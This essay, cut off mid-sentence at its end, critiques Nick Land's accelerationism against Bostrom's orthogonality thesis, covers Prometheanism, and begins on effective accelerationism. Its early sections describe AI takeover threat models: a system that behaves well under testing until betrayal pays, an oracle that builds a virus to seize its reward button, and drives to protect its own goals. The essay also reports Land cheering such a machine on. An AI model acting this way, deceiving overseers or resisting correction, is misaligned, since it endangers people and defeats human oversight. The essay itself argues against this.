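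Such a machine might cooperate with its makers as long as cooperation produced more decimals. But if it expected to produce more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. This is a large part of why safety researchers don't think a good record in tests proves that a system is safe.

The argument is strongest for a machine that pursues one goal without limit and faces no rivals. Bostrom himself says that competition between equally powerful agents complicates it in ways nobody fully understands, and a machine with modest or short-term goals would have much less to gain from seizing resources.

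### What Land puts in its place

Land accepts the drives and uses them against the orthogonality thesis. *Of Machines and Monkeys* (Pollack, 2017), a critical blog post, reproduces the central passage of Land's "Against Orthogonality", where he claims that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". As evidence, he says that every final value (or final goal) in nature began as a merely useful one and grew out of proportion, which he calls "hypertrophy". For example, animals that enjoyed eating ate more and left more offspring, and now people eat for pleasure when they aren't hungry.

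In "Will-to-Think" he adds an argument about what to trust. Put together, his case runs like this:

1. Any advanced intelligence will pursue the basic drives, whatever else it pursues.
2. Nature has only ever produced final values by overgrowing useful ones.
3. So the basic drives are the only real final values, and the greatest of them is the drive to become more intelligent.
4. A mind that optimizes its own intelligence will outcompete any mind that does not.
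5. A better mind would deal better with any problem, including the problem of what to do.
6. So nothing deserves more trust than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing.
7. So people should create minds that improve themselves, and should not tie them to human values.

Steps (1) to (4) are about how minds arise and how they fare against one another. The argument moves from fact to value between (5) and (6). The phrase "the problem of what to do" in (5) covers both finding the best route to a goal and finding the best goal, and a mind could be better at finding routes without having any authority over goals. Land uses "will-to-think" to mean accepting (6) and so putting the growth of intelligence above every fixed value. He thinks the alternative is "self-destructively contradictory".

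The most common objection to Land is that a machine with only these drives would doom humanity. He replies that this expresses fear and is not an argument. He is right about (1) to (4), because a forecast can be both dreadful and true. But (7) is a recommendation, and the possibility that everyone might die is a strong reason to reject it.

"Pythia Unbound" shows how far Land is willing to take this argument. Bostrom had discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. An essay by Ross Andersen, quoted in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, describes it as a computer cluster with only a small speaker or a text channel. Even an AI this limited could be dangerous if its makers reward it by pressing a button and its goal is to have the button pressed as often as possible. In this scenario, it gives good answers until people depend on it. Then someone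 asks it to cure a rare disease, and it supplies the genetic code for a virus that is really a tiny machine. The virus turns the Earth into equipment for pressing the button and defending it, even against the Sun's eventual expansion.

Safety researchers tell this story as a warning. Land disputes almost none of its facts, but he cheers the machine on and urges it to forget the button, improve its mind and turn the solar system into computing machinery. This advice is awkward for his own theory. If every advanced intelligence outgrew its starting goal, the machine would have lost interest in the button by itself. But in the story, it keeps pressing the button even after it becomes clever enough to take over the world.

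### Why useful aims need not become final

Land's evidence for (3) does show that useful aims can turn into final ones. Misers first want money for what it buys, then come to want it for its own sake. But if this is how nature makes final values, then the resulting values are real, and most of them are not on Omohundro's list. People care about music, their children, revenge and football. Land has mistaken where values come from for what they are. These desires may have grown out of ones that helped somebody survive, but a parent who sits up with a sick child isn't pursuing resource acquisition.

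Land's examples of the drives are self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He leaves out another drive on Omohundro's list, the protection of existing goals. Bostrom thinks this drive is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can copy itself and switch bodies. For such an agent, surviving may largely mean keeping the same goal. So if the basic drives were the only real purposes, one of those purposes would be to resist the transformation that Land expects.

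Land has a better argument than the one from nature. According to *Anthropol*, an unsigned summary of his 2015 lectures, he complained that making paperclips does nothing to make the paperclip maximizer cleverer. A machine that becomes vastly more intelligent must be strongly disposed to improve its own mind, so it seems odd to suppose that its deepest motive is something unrelated. In another post, "Stupid Monsters", he argues that such a mind would have to work on itself, and would examine its values as well as its methods. Human beings, for example, invented contraception even though evolution had shaped them to spread their genes.

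This example is a good one, and the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky also uses it as evidence that developers will struggle to give a machine the goals they intend. It shows that training for one goal can produce a mind that wants something else, but not that the mind will want intelligence. Humans who stopped maximizing their genes generally did not start maximizing thought instead. People can also work very hard on a skill for the sake of something else. An athlete may train all day for ten years because she wants a medal, and she can examine that ambition closely and keep it.

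Bostrom also gives reasons to doubt that every agent wants more intelligence, even as a means to other goals. Thinking takes time and hardware, and an agent with reliable advisers may do better to consult them. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects a very strong motive for self-improvement mainly in a machine that has large ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Since that is the case people worry about, the sea squirt doesn't refute Land's forecast, though it does count against a universal law that minds seek more intelligence.

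On Bostrom's view, a machine could value its own intelligence above everything else. It would occupy one point on his graph, alongside machines that value pi or paperclips. To refute him, Land has to show that no machine can exist at the other points or stay there.

### Whether selection would decide the matter

Land tries to show this through competition. Suppose two machines can each double their resources every round by reinvesting everything. One has growth as its only goal, while the other uses a little of its resources to make paperclips, so its resources multiply by 1.98 instead of 2. After a hundred rounds, the first machine is about 2.7 times as large as the second, and after a thousand it is about 23,000 times as large. A mind without such small distractions therefore has a real advantage in a long contest.

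But a patient paperclip maximizer would foresee this. It could reinvest everything until it had no rivals left, and make its paperclips afterwards. During the contest it would behave just like the machine that wants only to grow, so competition wouldn't favour either one. Premise (4) compares minds that improve themselves with minds that don't, and the paperclip maximizer improves itself. Land needs competition to favour minds that pursue self-improvement for its own sake, which is a different and much weaker claim.

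Competition can also end with what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and could set policy for the whole world. Such an agent could keep an eccentric goal for as long as it liked. Land thinks any such escape from competition is temporary at best. In his view, Darwinian selection has no limits that matter to us, and "everything of value has been built in Hell", by the death of whatever failed to adapt.

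His readers have argued online about whether this is so. One critic answered that people could decide against unlimited selection, just as a body can have an immune system that doesn't lose to infection. A world government, the critic said, could in principle choose civilization's direction. A defender of Land replied that neither would limit evolution, and that the only real alternative to evolution is stagnation. The critic responded that thinking also involves variation and selection, but of a much milder kind, since people can drop a bad idea without dying. They can also learn a great deal of mathematics without changing their values, and when their values do change, it is often because of a deeper and more stable value.

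The defender then asked whether an early hominid and a modern European share any such deeper values, and whether anyone would want his younger self to fix the values of the person he has become. The critic thought that letting the younger self do this would mostly be wise, provided that each self was humble enough to leave room for the other. Most adults are glad that their values have changed since they were ten, which supports Land's suspicion of fixed goals. But they judge the change by the values they hold now, and they already held many of those at ten, such as affection for their parents.

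In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, December 2025), a long and deliberately rude attack, the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani argues that even if selection did favour the kind of minds Land describes, that would not make them good. Saying that one mind outcompetes another only reports which one survived and doesn't justify anything. Negarestani also separates what survives from what selection favoured. A bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy, but cold winters select only for the warmth, and the weight is a side effect. A company may beat its rivals because it is cleverer, or because it has a patent, a subsidy or friends in government. Concluding that the market was selecting for intelligence therefore requires research into why the company won.

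Land's best answer is that nobody can judge the winners from a neutral position, because selection also produced human ideas of goodness. People who condemn the results of selection are therefore relying on one of those results. This is true, but it doesn't show that their judgment is wrong. Selection also produced the human ability to count, and seven plus five is twelve whether or not the answer helps anyone survive. Similarly, a moral standard that emerged from violent competition doesn't have to approve of violence.

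Pollack starts from Land's naturalism but reaches a different conclusion. If the universe has no purpose, nobody has to adopt the growth of intelligence as his own purpose, and Pollack says he might choose the health and happiness of human societies instead. Land had dismissed such human priorities as "monkey business", and Pollack replies that he is "with the monkeys" on this question.

### Gandhi and the two pills

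Safety researchers use a thought experiment to explain why an agent would protect its goals, and it makes the disagreement more precise. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows that he would then kill, and he now thinks killing is wrong. He judges the pill by his current values because they are the only ones he has, so it doesn't matter to him that he would approve of killing after taking it.

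Land thinks this case is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what he would become. He proposes a different pill, which will make Gandhi enormously cleverer but may also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't foresee how they would change, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning. In Land's view, anyone who wants this pill has the will-to-think, and anyone who refuses it for fear of losing their present values ranks something above intelligence. He calls the choice "a Boolean dilemma", meaning the answer can only be yes or no.

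Gandhi could treat his pill as an ordinary risk. Let G be the good that a much cleverer Gandhi would do with his present values, L the harm he would do if he lost them, and q the chance of losing them. Judged by his present values, he should take the pill if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. If the harm would be ten times as great as the good, he should take it when q is below one in eleven. So we can't tell from his choice whether he trusts anything above intelligence, because a Gandhi who uses intelligence purely as a tool might accept Land's pill, and one who loves thinking might refuse it because the odds were bad.

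Land would presumably reply that Gandhi can't estimate q because he isn't clever enough to understand what the pill would do. That may be true, but having no idea how likely he is to become a monster is a poor reason for optimism.

It also doesn't help to say that the cleverer Gandhi will be glad he took the pill, because the murderous Gandhi would be glad too. Land can answer that the cleverer Gandhi would have reasoned his way to his new values, and people do give weight to what they would believe after more thought. This is the most persuasive part of his case. But a pill could make someone better at mathematics and separately dull his sympathy, and then his new values would not come from his reasoning. Land doesn't say which kind of change his example involves. Gandhi would have some grounds to trust the pill if it changed his values through reasoning, but none if the change was only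 a side effect.

Another objection is that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a different pill that was less likely to damage his values. He could also first try to work out what it means to preserve a value, or which methods of thinking reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on aligning superintelligent AI, has given the best answer available to Land. She points out that although magic pills don't exist, thinking hard about ethics also tends to change a person's values. On her reading, Gandhi changes his values slightly whenever he looks for an alternative to the pill.

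This is partly right, although some people study ethics for years and keep the values they started with. But small changes in values are much safer than large ones. Parents send their children to university knowing that they may come back with different politics or no religion. Most accept this because the change is gradual, the students can argue with their teachers, and anyone can leave. Bostrom gives a bolder example of people who don't much like children but decide to have one because they expect to love it once it arrives. They know roughly how they will change, and millions of others have gone through it. Land's pill has none of the safeguards in either example.

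Land can still reply that a Gandhi who proceeds slowly will lose to someone who swallows the pill at once. That may be true in a race, but it repeats premise (4). It also means that the choice is yes-or-no only because of competition, which is a reason to examine how fierce the competition is and whether people could change it.

Land also has an argument that doesn't depend on rivals. He asks whether people should accept the will-to-think, and answers that they can't "agree to think about it without already deciding", because reasoning about the question means trusting reason to answer it. Someone who refuses to reason can't offer an argument either way.

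This argument works against someone who claims to distrust thinking altogether, but few of Land's opponents do. A person who thinks about a question relies on his own thinking for that question, but this doesn't commit him to making thought grow without limit. He may think carefully at two in the morning and conclude that he should stop thinking and go to bed. He might also trust a great chess player to find the best move for White, but not to tell him which side he is playing. In the same way, he can accept that another mind thinks better than he does without committing himself to obeying it.

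### Taylor's oblique position

Taylor would take the pill. She reviewed Land's posts at length and accepts his criticism of people who want intelligence to serve human values exactly as they are, but she doesn't think he has shown that a paperclip maximizer is impossible. Bostrom treats intelligence and goals as orthogonal, meaning that they can vary independently. Land calls his view "diagonal" because he thinks goals move with intelligence as it increases. Taylor rejects both views. Her "obliqueness thesis" holds that intelligence constrains goals without fully determining them.

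One of her reasons is that values depend on concepts, and concepts change as a mind learns. She asks how a rabbit would prefer to have the stars rearranged into computers. The question has no answer, because a rabbit's desires concern things like grass and foxes. If the rabbit became intelligent enough to understand astronomy, it would have to extend its old desires to things they were never about, and it could do so in more than one way. A machine that wants paperclips could face the same difficulty, since it might have to decide whether something still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left.

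Her more technical reason is about how beliefs and values combine. An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the results. Suppose a farmer thinks rain and sun are equally likely, and a certain crop is worth 10 to him in either weather. Each kind of weather then contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. A second farmer gives rain a probability of 0.2 and sun 0.8, but values the crop at 25 in rain and 6.25 in sun. He gets 0.2 × 25 = 5 and 0.8 × 6.25 = 5. If their other valuations differ in the same proportions, the two farmers will make the same choices about everything, so nobody could work out their separate beliefs and values from their behaviour.

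More thinking and more evidence tend to narrow an agent's beliefs. Taylor argues that if beliefs and values can be exchanged for one another, it is hard to maintain that intelligence restricts beliefs but leaves values completely free. But some beliefs are about questions that no evidence or proof could settle. Two very intelligent agents could disagree about them forever, so intelligence doesn't determine everything.

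The example of the farmers doesn't establish quite as much as she wants. It shows that an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its choices alone. But Bostrom's thesis is about how a designer could build a mind, and a designer can look inside it and see which number stands for what. The rabbit example is a bigger problem for him, because any mind that learns will eventually have to reinterpret its goals. Bostrom notes in passing that an agent might change how it represents a goal when its picture of the world changes. He treats this as an exception, but it could be the usual case for a machine that learns a lot.

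Obliqueness offers no reassurance to people worried about extinction. Repeatedly revising its idea of a paperclip does not make a machine care more about people. Taylor's argument removes both the certainty that a superintelligence will keep a stupid goal and Land's assurance that it will arrive at a splendid one.

### Negarestani on reasons and authority

Land's post "Will-to-Think" ends with an argument about Pythia, his name for a pure, self-improving intelligence, after the priestess who spoke for the oracle at Delphi. He says that anything we consistently want gives us a reason to want Pythia, because a better mind would help us get it, and he concludes that "what we really want, is Pythia."

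Negarestani calls this a plain non sequitur. He needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is what he really wants. He traces the mistake to Land's use of Böhm-Bawerk, the economist of roundabout production. A fisherman who spends a week making a net wants fish, and he would still want fish if the net took him a year. Land concludes that because the means are necessary and take so long, they must be the goal. The objection defeats this inference, and to rescue it Land would have to return to premise (3) and show that every other want is unreal, which he hasn't done.

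The essay's wider complaint is that Land wants improvement without having to say what would count as improvement. Land's defender Vincent Lê has argued that superior intelligences would remove human illusions better than human arguments could, and that only time will tell who is right. Negarestani answers that people who say "only time will tell" are offering a reason, though they claim to have gone beyond reasons. Land uses the same kind of argument against opponents of the will-to-think, but Negarestani's is more successful because a person who argues for a conclusion does owe an answer to those who object.

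Negarestani, whose philosophy is a variety of Prometheanism, expects people to revise what being human means, so he isn't defending human nature as it stands. He thinks that a machine able to give reasons and accept correction would be entitled to the same standing as a person. People would then have duties towards it and could not treat it as a tool. But he denies that a system counts as intelligent at all if it can only be "admired, feared, or obeyed". Anything that claims authority over people must let them question it, challenge it and correct its mistakes.

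This is a convincing answer to (6). Trusting a better mind makes sense when it can explain itself, or at least when others can check its work, as patients trust a surgeon whose colleagues would notice if too many people died. Land's superintelligence would offer neither. But Negarestani chose to include reasons and accountability in his definition of "intelligence", just as Bostrom chose to leave them out. A paperclip maximizer would not count as intelligent under Negarestani's definition, but it could still outwit everyone who did. His argument gives people grounds for refusing to obey such a machine, but not a way to stop it.

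## What "Promethean" means and whether Land fits it

Commentators call Negarestani a Promethean because he calls for people to remake themselves through reason. Some also call Land one, although the two men disagree about nearly everything else. In the Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans, and whether the word suits Land depends largely on whom technology is meant to benefit.

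### The thief and his brother

Prometheus, a Titan, cheated Zeus out of the good meat at a sacrifice. Zeus retaliated by taking fire away from humans, and Prometheus stole it back for them. Zeus then chained him to a rock, where an eagle ate his liver every day. Zeus also sent Pandora, the first woman, to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, who took her in although Prometheus had warned him to accept nothing from Zeus. She opened a jar and let out sickness and toil, and only hope stayed inside. Prometheus's name means forethought, and Epimetheus's means hindsight. In Plato's version, Epimetheus hands out fur, claws and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so they need fire and tools.

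Enthusiasts for technology tend to end the story at the theft of fire. They see Prometheus as a rebel and Zeus as a symbol of every authority that wants to keep people helpless. Those who fear technology start from Prometheus's punishment and Pandora's jar. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus", and the philosopher Hans Jonas warned of a Prometheus finally unbound. *A Time of Monsters*, an essay on Shelley's novel, adds that Enlightenment writers used Prometheus as a symbol of both political liberation and technical mastery, and that people have confused the two ever since.

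In *On Ray Brassier and Prometheanism*, the writer Gyrus points to the beginning of the Prometheus myth, which both sides usually skip. Humans already had fire, and they lost it only because Prometheus had started a quarrel with Zeus. This makes humans bystanders in a fight between greater powers, which is closer to Land's picture of history than the heroic version is.

### The made and the given

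The philosopher Ray Brassier, who co-wrote the introduction to Land's collected writings, gave the clearest definition of Prometheanism in *Prometheanism and its Critics*. The essay appeared in Mackay and Avanessian's 2014 anthology, which also included Land's "Teleoplexy". On Brassier's definition, people have "no reason to assume a predetermined limit" to what they can achieve or to how far they can remake themselves and the world. He denies only that anyone can fix the limit beforehand, so a Promethean in his sense could still examine a particular technology, find it too dangerous and oppose it.

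Brassier wrote the essay to answer the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. A 2002 report from the US National Science Foundation had alarmed Dupuy by promising that combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science would transform civilization. Dupuy begins from Hannah Arendt's observation that people are shaped by conditions they never chose, such as mortality, and just as strongly by conditions they have made, such as cities. He concludes that people may reshape these conditions but should respect "the fragile equilibrium between the given and the made".

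One of Dupuy's reasons concerns suffering. Traditional cultures helped people make sense of pain, disease and death, whereas modern medicine treats all three as things to abolish, and nobody can find meaning in something they only want to get rid of. Another reason concerns purposes. Engineers who want to redesign the mind must first describe it as a mechanism, but the more completely they do so, the less anyone can say about what the redesigned human being ought to be like, because the description leaves out purposes. Dupuy also retells a fable in which a golem, an artificial man, begs the magician who made him to unmake him at once, since he has brought disorder into creation.

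Brassier replies that the fable assumes what it should prove. Disorder is an offence only if somebody arranged the world properly to begin with, and he thinks nobody did. Dupuy cites Ivan Illich, a Catholic critic of modern medicine, who wanted "reasonable limits" on health care and regarded birth, suffering and death as permanent features of human life. Brassier asks where the balance lies, and how much suffering, of what kinds, counts as permanent. In 1840, anybody would have called the pain of surgery unavoidable, but within ten years anaesthetic had made it avoidable. People have learned to find meaning in illness, but it doesn't follow that a life without illness would have none.

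These replies succeed against the idea of a sacred balance, but Dupuy's worry still holds in a secular form. Removing one species from a coral reef may wreck it, even though nobody designed the reef. Brassier is right that we often can't say where such a balance lies until we have upset it. That seems to me a reason to take small, reversible steps, and he doesn't consider it.

Brassier is less convincing about purposes. He holds that reason is the ability to make rules and be bound by them, and that rules can arise out of physical patterns. If so, a mechanical description of the brain need not rule out purposes, just as a wiring diagram of a chess computer doesn't rule out the rules of chess. But this doesn't settle which purposes to choose, and people who could rewire their own desires would need to know that. Brassier presents his account as the start of a research programme, and Gyrus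 complains that Brassier has little else to offer on the point.

Gyrus also finds a double standard. Brassier distrusts anyone who tells us that our suffering means something, yet he accepts the novelist J. G. Ballard's remark that "all progress is savage and violent" and adds only that some savageries are better than others. Why should suffering for progress be more acceptable than suffering for meaning? Brassier could answer that progress can be checked, as when a patient who endures a drug trial may learn that the drug works. That difference helps his case only if those who suffer have agreed to it or stand to benefit, and he doesn't say who should decide.

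### Shame before the machine

Günther Anders, a German-Jewish exile who wrote under the threat of nuclear war, thought people's trouble with technology was closer to embarrassment than to pride. He used "Promethean shame" to describe what people feel when faced with things they have made that are better than they are. Triple Ampersand's *Promethean Shame in the Age of Rationalist Cults* (2025) traces the feeling to mortality, because a person who wears out can't be replaced with an identical one, as a factory part can.

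The essay's modern example is the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who takes up to 100 supplements a day and uses data to manage his body in the hope of not dying. The example is only partly convincing, because people wanted to live forever long before there were machines to envy. But Johnson is trying to become more like a well-maintained machine, which sounds like what Anders described.

Anders's second complaint is harder to dismiss. People who act through large technical systems can no longer trace the results of their actions. Somebody who drives to a climate protest, for instance, has no practical way to work out whether the trip did more good than harm. Anders concluded that technology had become the subject of history and that everyone was turning into a cog. Land says nearly the same thing, but the idea horrified Anders, so a person can accept much of Land's description without sharing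 his enthusiasm.

Anders's idea also suggests an unkind reading of Land's early work. Mackay and Avanessian write that the Warwick writers sided with the Terminator, the killer robot of James Cameron's films, against the humans it hunts. Someone ashamed of being human might well side with the machine. Even if shame explains why this position appealed to them, it doesn't make the position false.

### The left's programme of mastery

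In their 2013 manifesto, Srnicek and Williams call for a "Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment", a phrase that Stanford Humanities Center's *A Tale of Two Prometheuses (II)* singles out for attack. They contrast this with "folk politics", their name for the left's fondness for local projects, direct action and leaderless organizations. They think these methods can't deal with anything as large and abstract as the climate or the financial system. According to Mackay and Avanessian, Srnicek and Williams's practical demands were a new intellectual infrastructure, far-reaching media reform and a rebuilding of working-class power.

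The theory behind this comes from Marx. In his notes on machinery, he observed that factory workers become "conscious linkages" in an automatic system. But he distinguished their dependence on the machines from their subjection to the owner's profit, so the same machines might give workers free time under different ownership. People often overlook this distinction. Kjøsen, a Marxist media scholar, gives the example of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity to transform every part of human life, including death, but still expects a need for "business models".

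Elsewhere, Williams is more modest than "maximal mastery", with its suggestion of a planner who knows everything. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* quotes Williams's call for "improvisatory" action that works with whatever contingencies it meets. The Greeks called this sort of cunning *metis*, the skill a sailor uses to reach port without controlling the wind.

Mastery over society is harder to justify, because society consists of other people. An engineer who masters a river has to answer to the people downstream, but a party that masters society governs the people it should answer to. The manifesto also defends "secrecy, verticality, and exclusion", which the Stanford essay says could pass for a Silicon Valley start-up's sales copy. Galloway, in *Brometheanism*, calls this kind of accelerationism paternalistic and says it is what dot-com entrepreneurs want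 to hear from the left. Its appeal to entrepreneurs is a weak objection, but its paternalism is a serious one unless the programme includes some way to remove the masters. Even Mackay and Avanessian, who are sympathetic, say that the left needs incentives to replace profit, or it may end up with a bureaucracy presiding over the remains of what capitalism built.

Negarestani's "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014) gives the programme a philosophical basis and a better account of control. He thinks humans are distinctive because they give and ask for reasons. Anyone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, and commitments have unforeseen consequences. Politicians who declared all men equal, for example, later had to explain why women and slaves didn't count, and some of them changed their idea of who "men" were. Negarestani thinks anyone who takes the idea of the human seriously will likewise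 have to revise it. He calls this power of revision "inhuman", but it is inside people and has nothing to do with replacing them.

Negarestani's hero is therefore the engineer, the "agent of revision and construction". A good engineer treats a system as a hypothesis and may change one level of it by altering another. A city, for example, might reduce traffic jams by changing school hours instead of widening the roads. Negarestani likewise calls liberation a project, which takes long, patient work, and doubts that any sudden uprising could achieve it.

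O'Sullivan objects that there is more to people than reasoning, and that art and feeling also change what they are. He also points out that Negarestani's theory and Land's both describe a process that evaluates itself and revises the past from the standpoint of a future it is helping to build. Mackay and Avanessian even describe Negarestani's human being as "impersonally piloted", with reason in the role Land gives to capital. Still, people take part in reasoning by objecting, and a good objection can change where it goes, whereas Land treats an objection as one more thing that slows the process down.

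### Who gets the fire

The philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim count Land as a Promethean. In the chapter *Accelerationism* of their book *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), they call accelerationists this century's "standard-bearers of Promethean mythos" and list Land and Yarvin on the right, and Brassier and Negarestani on the left. They say the whole group shares a dislike of narrowly local politics and a wish for large-scale change through technology.

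By that standard Land qualifies easily. He also meets half of Brassier's definition, since he recognizes no predetermined limit to what technology may transform, and O'Sullivan reads Land's attack on the Cathedral as a complaint that it holds back the Promethean impulse. But Brassier's definition is about what *we* can achieve. Brassier opens his essay with the thought that time will do something with us whatever we do, and he asks whether we should try to do something with time. Land answers no, and he rejects the question of which future people want because, as Williams summarizes him in e-flux, he takes capitalism to be "the ultimate agent of history".

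Fluss and Frim also mock accelerationist jargon, such as "mutational driver" and "closed positive feedback loop". Phrases like these can describe a change without mentioning anyone who makes it, so two writers can both use them even if one is describing human mastery and the other human defeat.

Mackay and Avanessian apply "Promethean" to Brassier, Negarestani and the designer Benedict Singleton, and contrast them with Land. They have published all of these men. Negarestani is harsher, writing in his Triple Ampersand essay that the future becomes "an alibi for surrender" in Land's hands. He concedes that no amount of thinking can steer some events, but he compares thinking to the design of a steering gear, which can't control a storm but can still keep a ship's course correctable.

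Other people gave Land the label "Promethean." He doesn't seem to have claimed it, though he may have done so somewhere, since his writings are scattered over thirty years and several blogs.

I think the critics who say Land isn't Promethean are right. Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. In "Machinic Desire", an artificial intelligence assembles itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. If the myth applies at all, the machine is the thief, humans are in the position of Zeus, and they don't get back what was stolen. Land admires the machine, but that doesn't make him a champion of human power. Andreessen, who thinks the techno-capital machine works for people, is much closer to the original story.

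A Promethean and a follower of Land might both tell a government to leave an AI company alone. The difference between them would become clear only when the company's AI did something that people did not want. The Promethean would look for a way to correct it or turn it off, and the follower of Land would regard that as the human security system at work.

### An engineer who automates her own job

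Suppose an engineer spends a year writing software that does her job. She looks like Negarestani's agent of revision, but also like one of Marx's conscious linkages, working for a system that is about to replace her.

Her skill doesn't determine which she is. If she owns the business, she can keep the income and work one day a week, but if she is an employee, her employer can dismiss her as soon as the software works. The code is the same either way, but the owner decides what it is for and gets the time it saves.

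Land could reply that she never had a decision to make, because a colleague would have written the software if she had refused. Suppose ten engineers could each write it, and each earns 100,000 a year. Anyone who writes it gets a bonus of 20,000, but if even one of them does, all ten lose their jobs. They would all be better off if nobody wrote it. But let p be the chance that at least one of the other nine will. Counting one year's pay, she gets an average of (1 − p) × 100,000 if she refuses and 20,000 if she writes it, so she does better by writing it whenever p is above 0.8. Even if she thinks each colleague is 80 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that all nine will is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. That makes p about 87 per cent, which is high enough for her to write it.

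All ten understand the technology perfectly, and none of them controls what happens. This illustrates Land's runaway well without assuming that capital has purposes of its own. It requires only that people can't rely on one another. An engineer acting alone is therefore mostly an instrument. If the ten could make a binding agreement to refuse, or to share what the software saves, each would have a reason to keep the agreement, and engineers who can bargain together in this way have some claim to be masters.

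Some engineers never ask what their work will do. Shulamith Firestone, the radical feminist, imagined a scientist who comes home and announces that he found out how to clone people that day, so now they can go skiing in Aspen. He has mastered his subject about as completely as anyone could, but he hasn't thought about the consequences of his discovery.

### Which technology?

Land's technocapital and the left's maximal mastery both wrongly make "technology" sound like one thing that people must accept or refuse whole. The Stanford Humanities Center essay points out that almost nobody opposes tools and planning as such, since even a campaign against them would need both. People who call their opponents primitive are usually defending one set of techniques, and the institutions around it, against another. For example, the critic Marshall Berman, a defender of Prometheanism, saw that the plans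 of solar and wind power advocates in the 1960s would have required an enormously complex reorganization of everyday life, even though the advocates sounded like enemies of progress.

The essay borrows historian of technology Lewis Mumford's distinction between "monotechnics", which serve profit, production and power, and "polytechnics", a variety of techniques that serve human and other life. It also quotes the sociologist Michael Löwy, who argues that a better society would have to close some industries instead of taking them over.

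Land replies that competition determines which techniques are adopted and people merely go along with it. The historical record doesn't support this very well. France and Germany are both rich capitalist countries that trade with each other, but France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power while Germany has shut its last reactors, and much of that difference is due to politics.

This criticism applies less to Srnicek and Williams, because they separate technology from capital. But they also need to distinguish between technologies. A new owner could run a power grid for the public with few changes, whereas a video feed tuned to keep people watching would need to be redesigned for a different purpose. Other left accelerationists did examine specific technologies. In the same anthology, Tiziana Terranova asked what people could build from digital currencies and social media outside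 the control of states and companies.

Triple Ampersand's essay on Promethean shame makes a related complaint about AI. It argues that pessimists, who expect AI to subjugate us, and optimists, who expect us to subjugate it, both treat it as something foreign. The essay prefers the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's view that humans and their tools developed together, which he explained through the myth of Epimetheus, who forgot to save a gift for humans. That may well be true of tools in general, but it settles little about any particular one, since even a tool as old as fire can still burn houses down.

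Ambition and restraint no longer look like opposites once people consider each technology separately. The Stanford essay ends its survey with David Schwartzman's "solar communism", an economy that runs entirely on renewable energy, with mixed crops and many more greenhouses. Creating it would be one of the largest engineering projects anyone has attempted, but a good part of the plan consists of deciding what not to build. Schwartzman would confine industry so that it stopped degrading the rest of nature, and he calls this a radical application of the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it.

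## Effective accelerationism and techno-optimism

Schwartzman's plan requires someone to decide which industries to close. Effective accelerationists don't want anyone to have that power. They think inventors, investors and customers discover what is worth building by trying things out, and that people who slow them down do harm, even if they mean well.

### How e/acc began

The movement grew out of audio chats on Twitter, where Beff Jezos and Bayeslord used to talk at three or four in the morning to perhaps twenty people. Its founders described the chats in a public conversation with Andreessen in March 2023, which diyhpl.us roughly transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They enjoyed making fun of AI safety researchers and effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of them see AI as a leading danger.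 The name "effective accelerationism" began as a joke at their expense.

Bayeslord was also seriously worried about worldwide surveillance under a world government. He took Nick Bostrom to be recommending this in a 2019 paper on the possibility that some future invention would make civilization very easy to destroy. As people who feared AI gained money and political connections, Bayeslord began to think that something of the kind might happen.

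Beff Jezos announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reproduces several of the first replies, from people asking what it was. Bayeslord told Andreessen that the founders had been too busy to write long defences of their principles, and that this had left critics with little to attack.

In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and founded the AI company Extropic. His account had about 67,000 followers by then, according to Studio Dirt. Verdon has said that he wanted to counter despair. He knew talented people who had read so much about AI catastrophe that they had lost hope in the future, and he had heard of some who killed themselves. He also advised engineers who felt crushed by bureaucracy at large technology companies to quit and start their own companies. These motives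 explain why e/acc is so cheerful, but they don't show that its claims are true.

### The thermodynamic argument

On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that starts from physics and ends with a programme. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter driven by a source of energy tends to form structures that capture more of that energy and give it off as heat.
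2. Living things are such structures, and so are minds, companies and markets.
3. A civilization of intelligent machines spreading through space would capture more energy than anything before it.
4. So the universe favours that future.
5. So people should help to bring it about.

Premise (1) comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. Bacteria in a dish of sugar are a simple example of what he wants to explain. They use the sugar's concentrated energy to make more bacteria, and warm the dish slightly as they do so.

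Verdon and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this. The exponential comes from a result in statistical physics that compares the chance of a sequence of events with the chance of the same sequence running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the events release, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. If Q is only ten times kT, a tiny amount of heat, the events are about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For an egg frying in a pan, the ratio is so much larger that nobody ever sees the process reverse.

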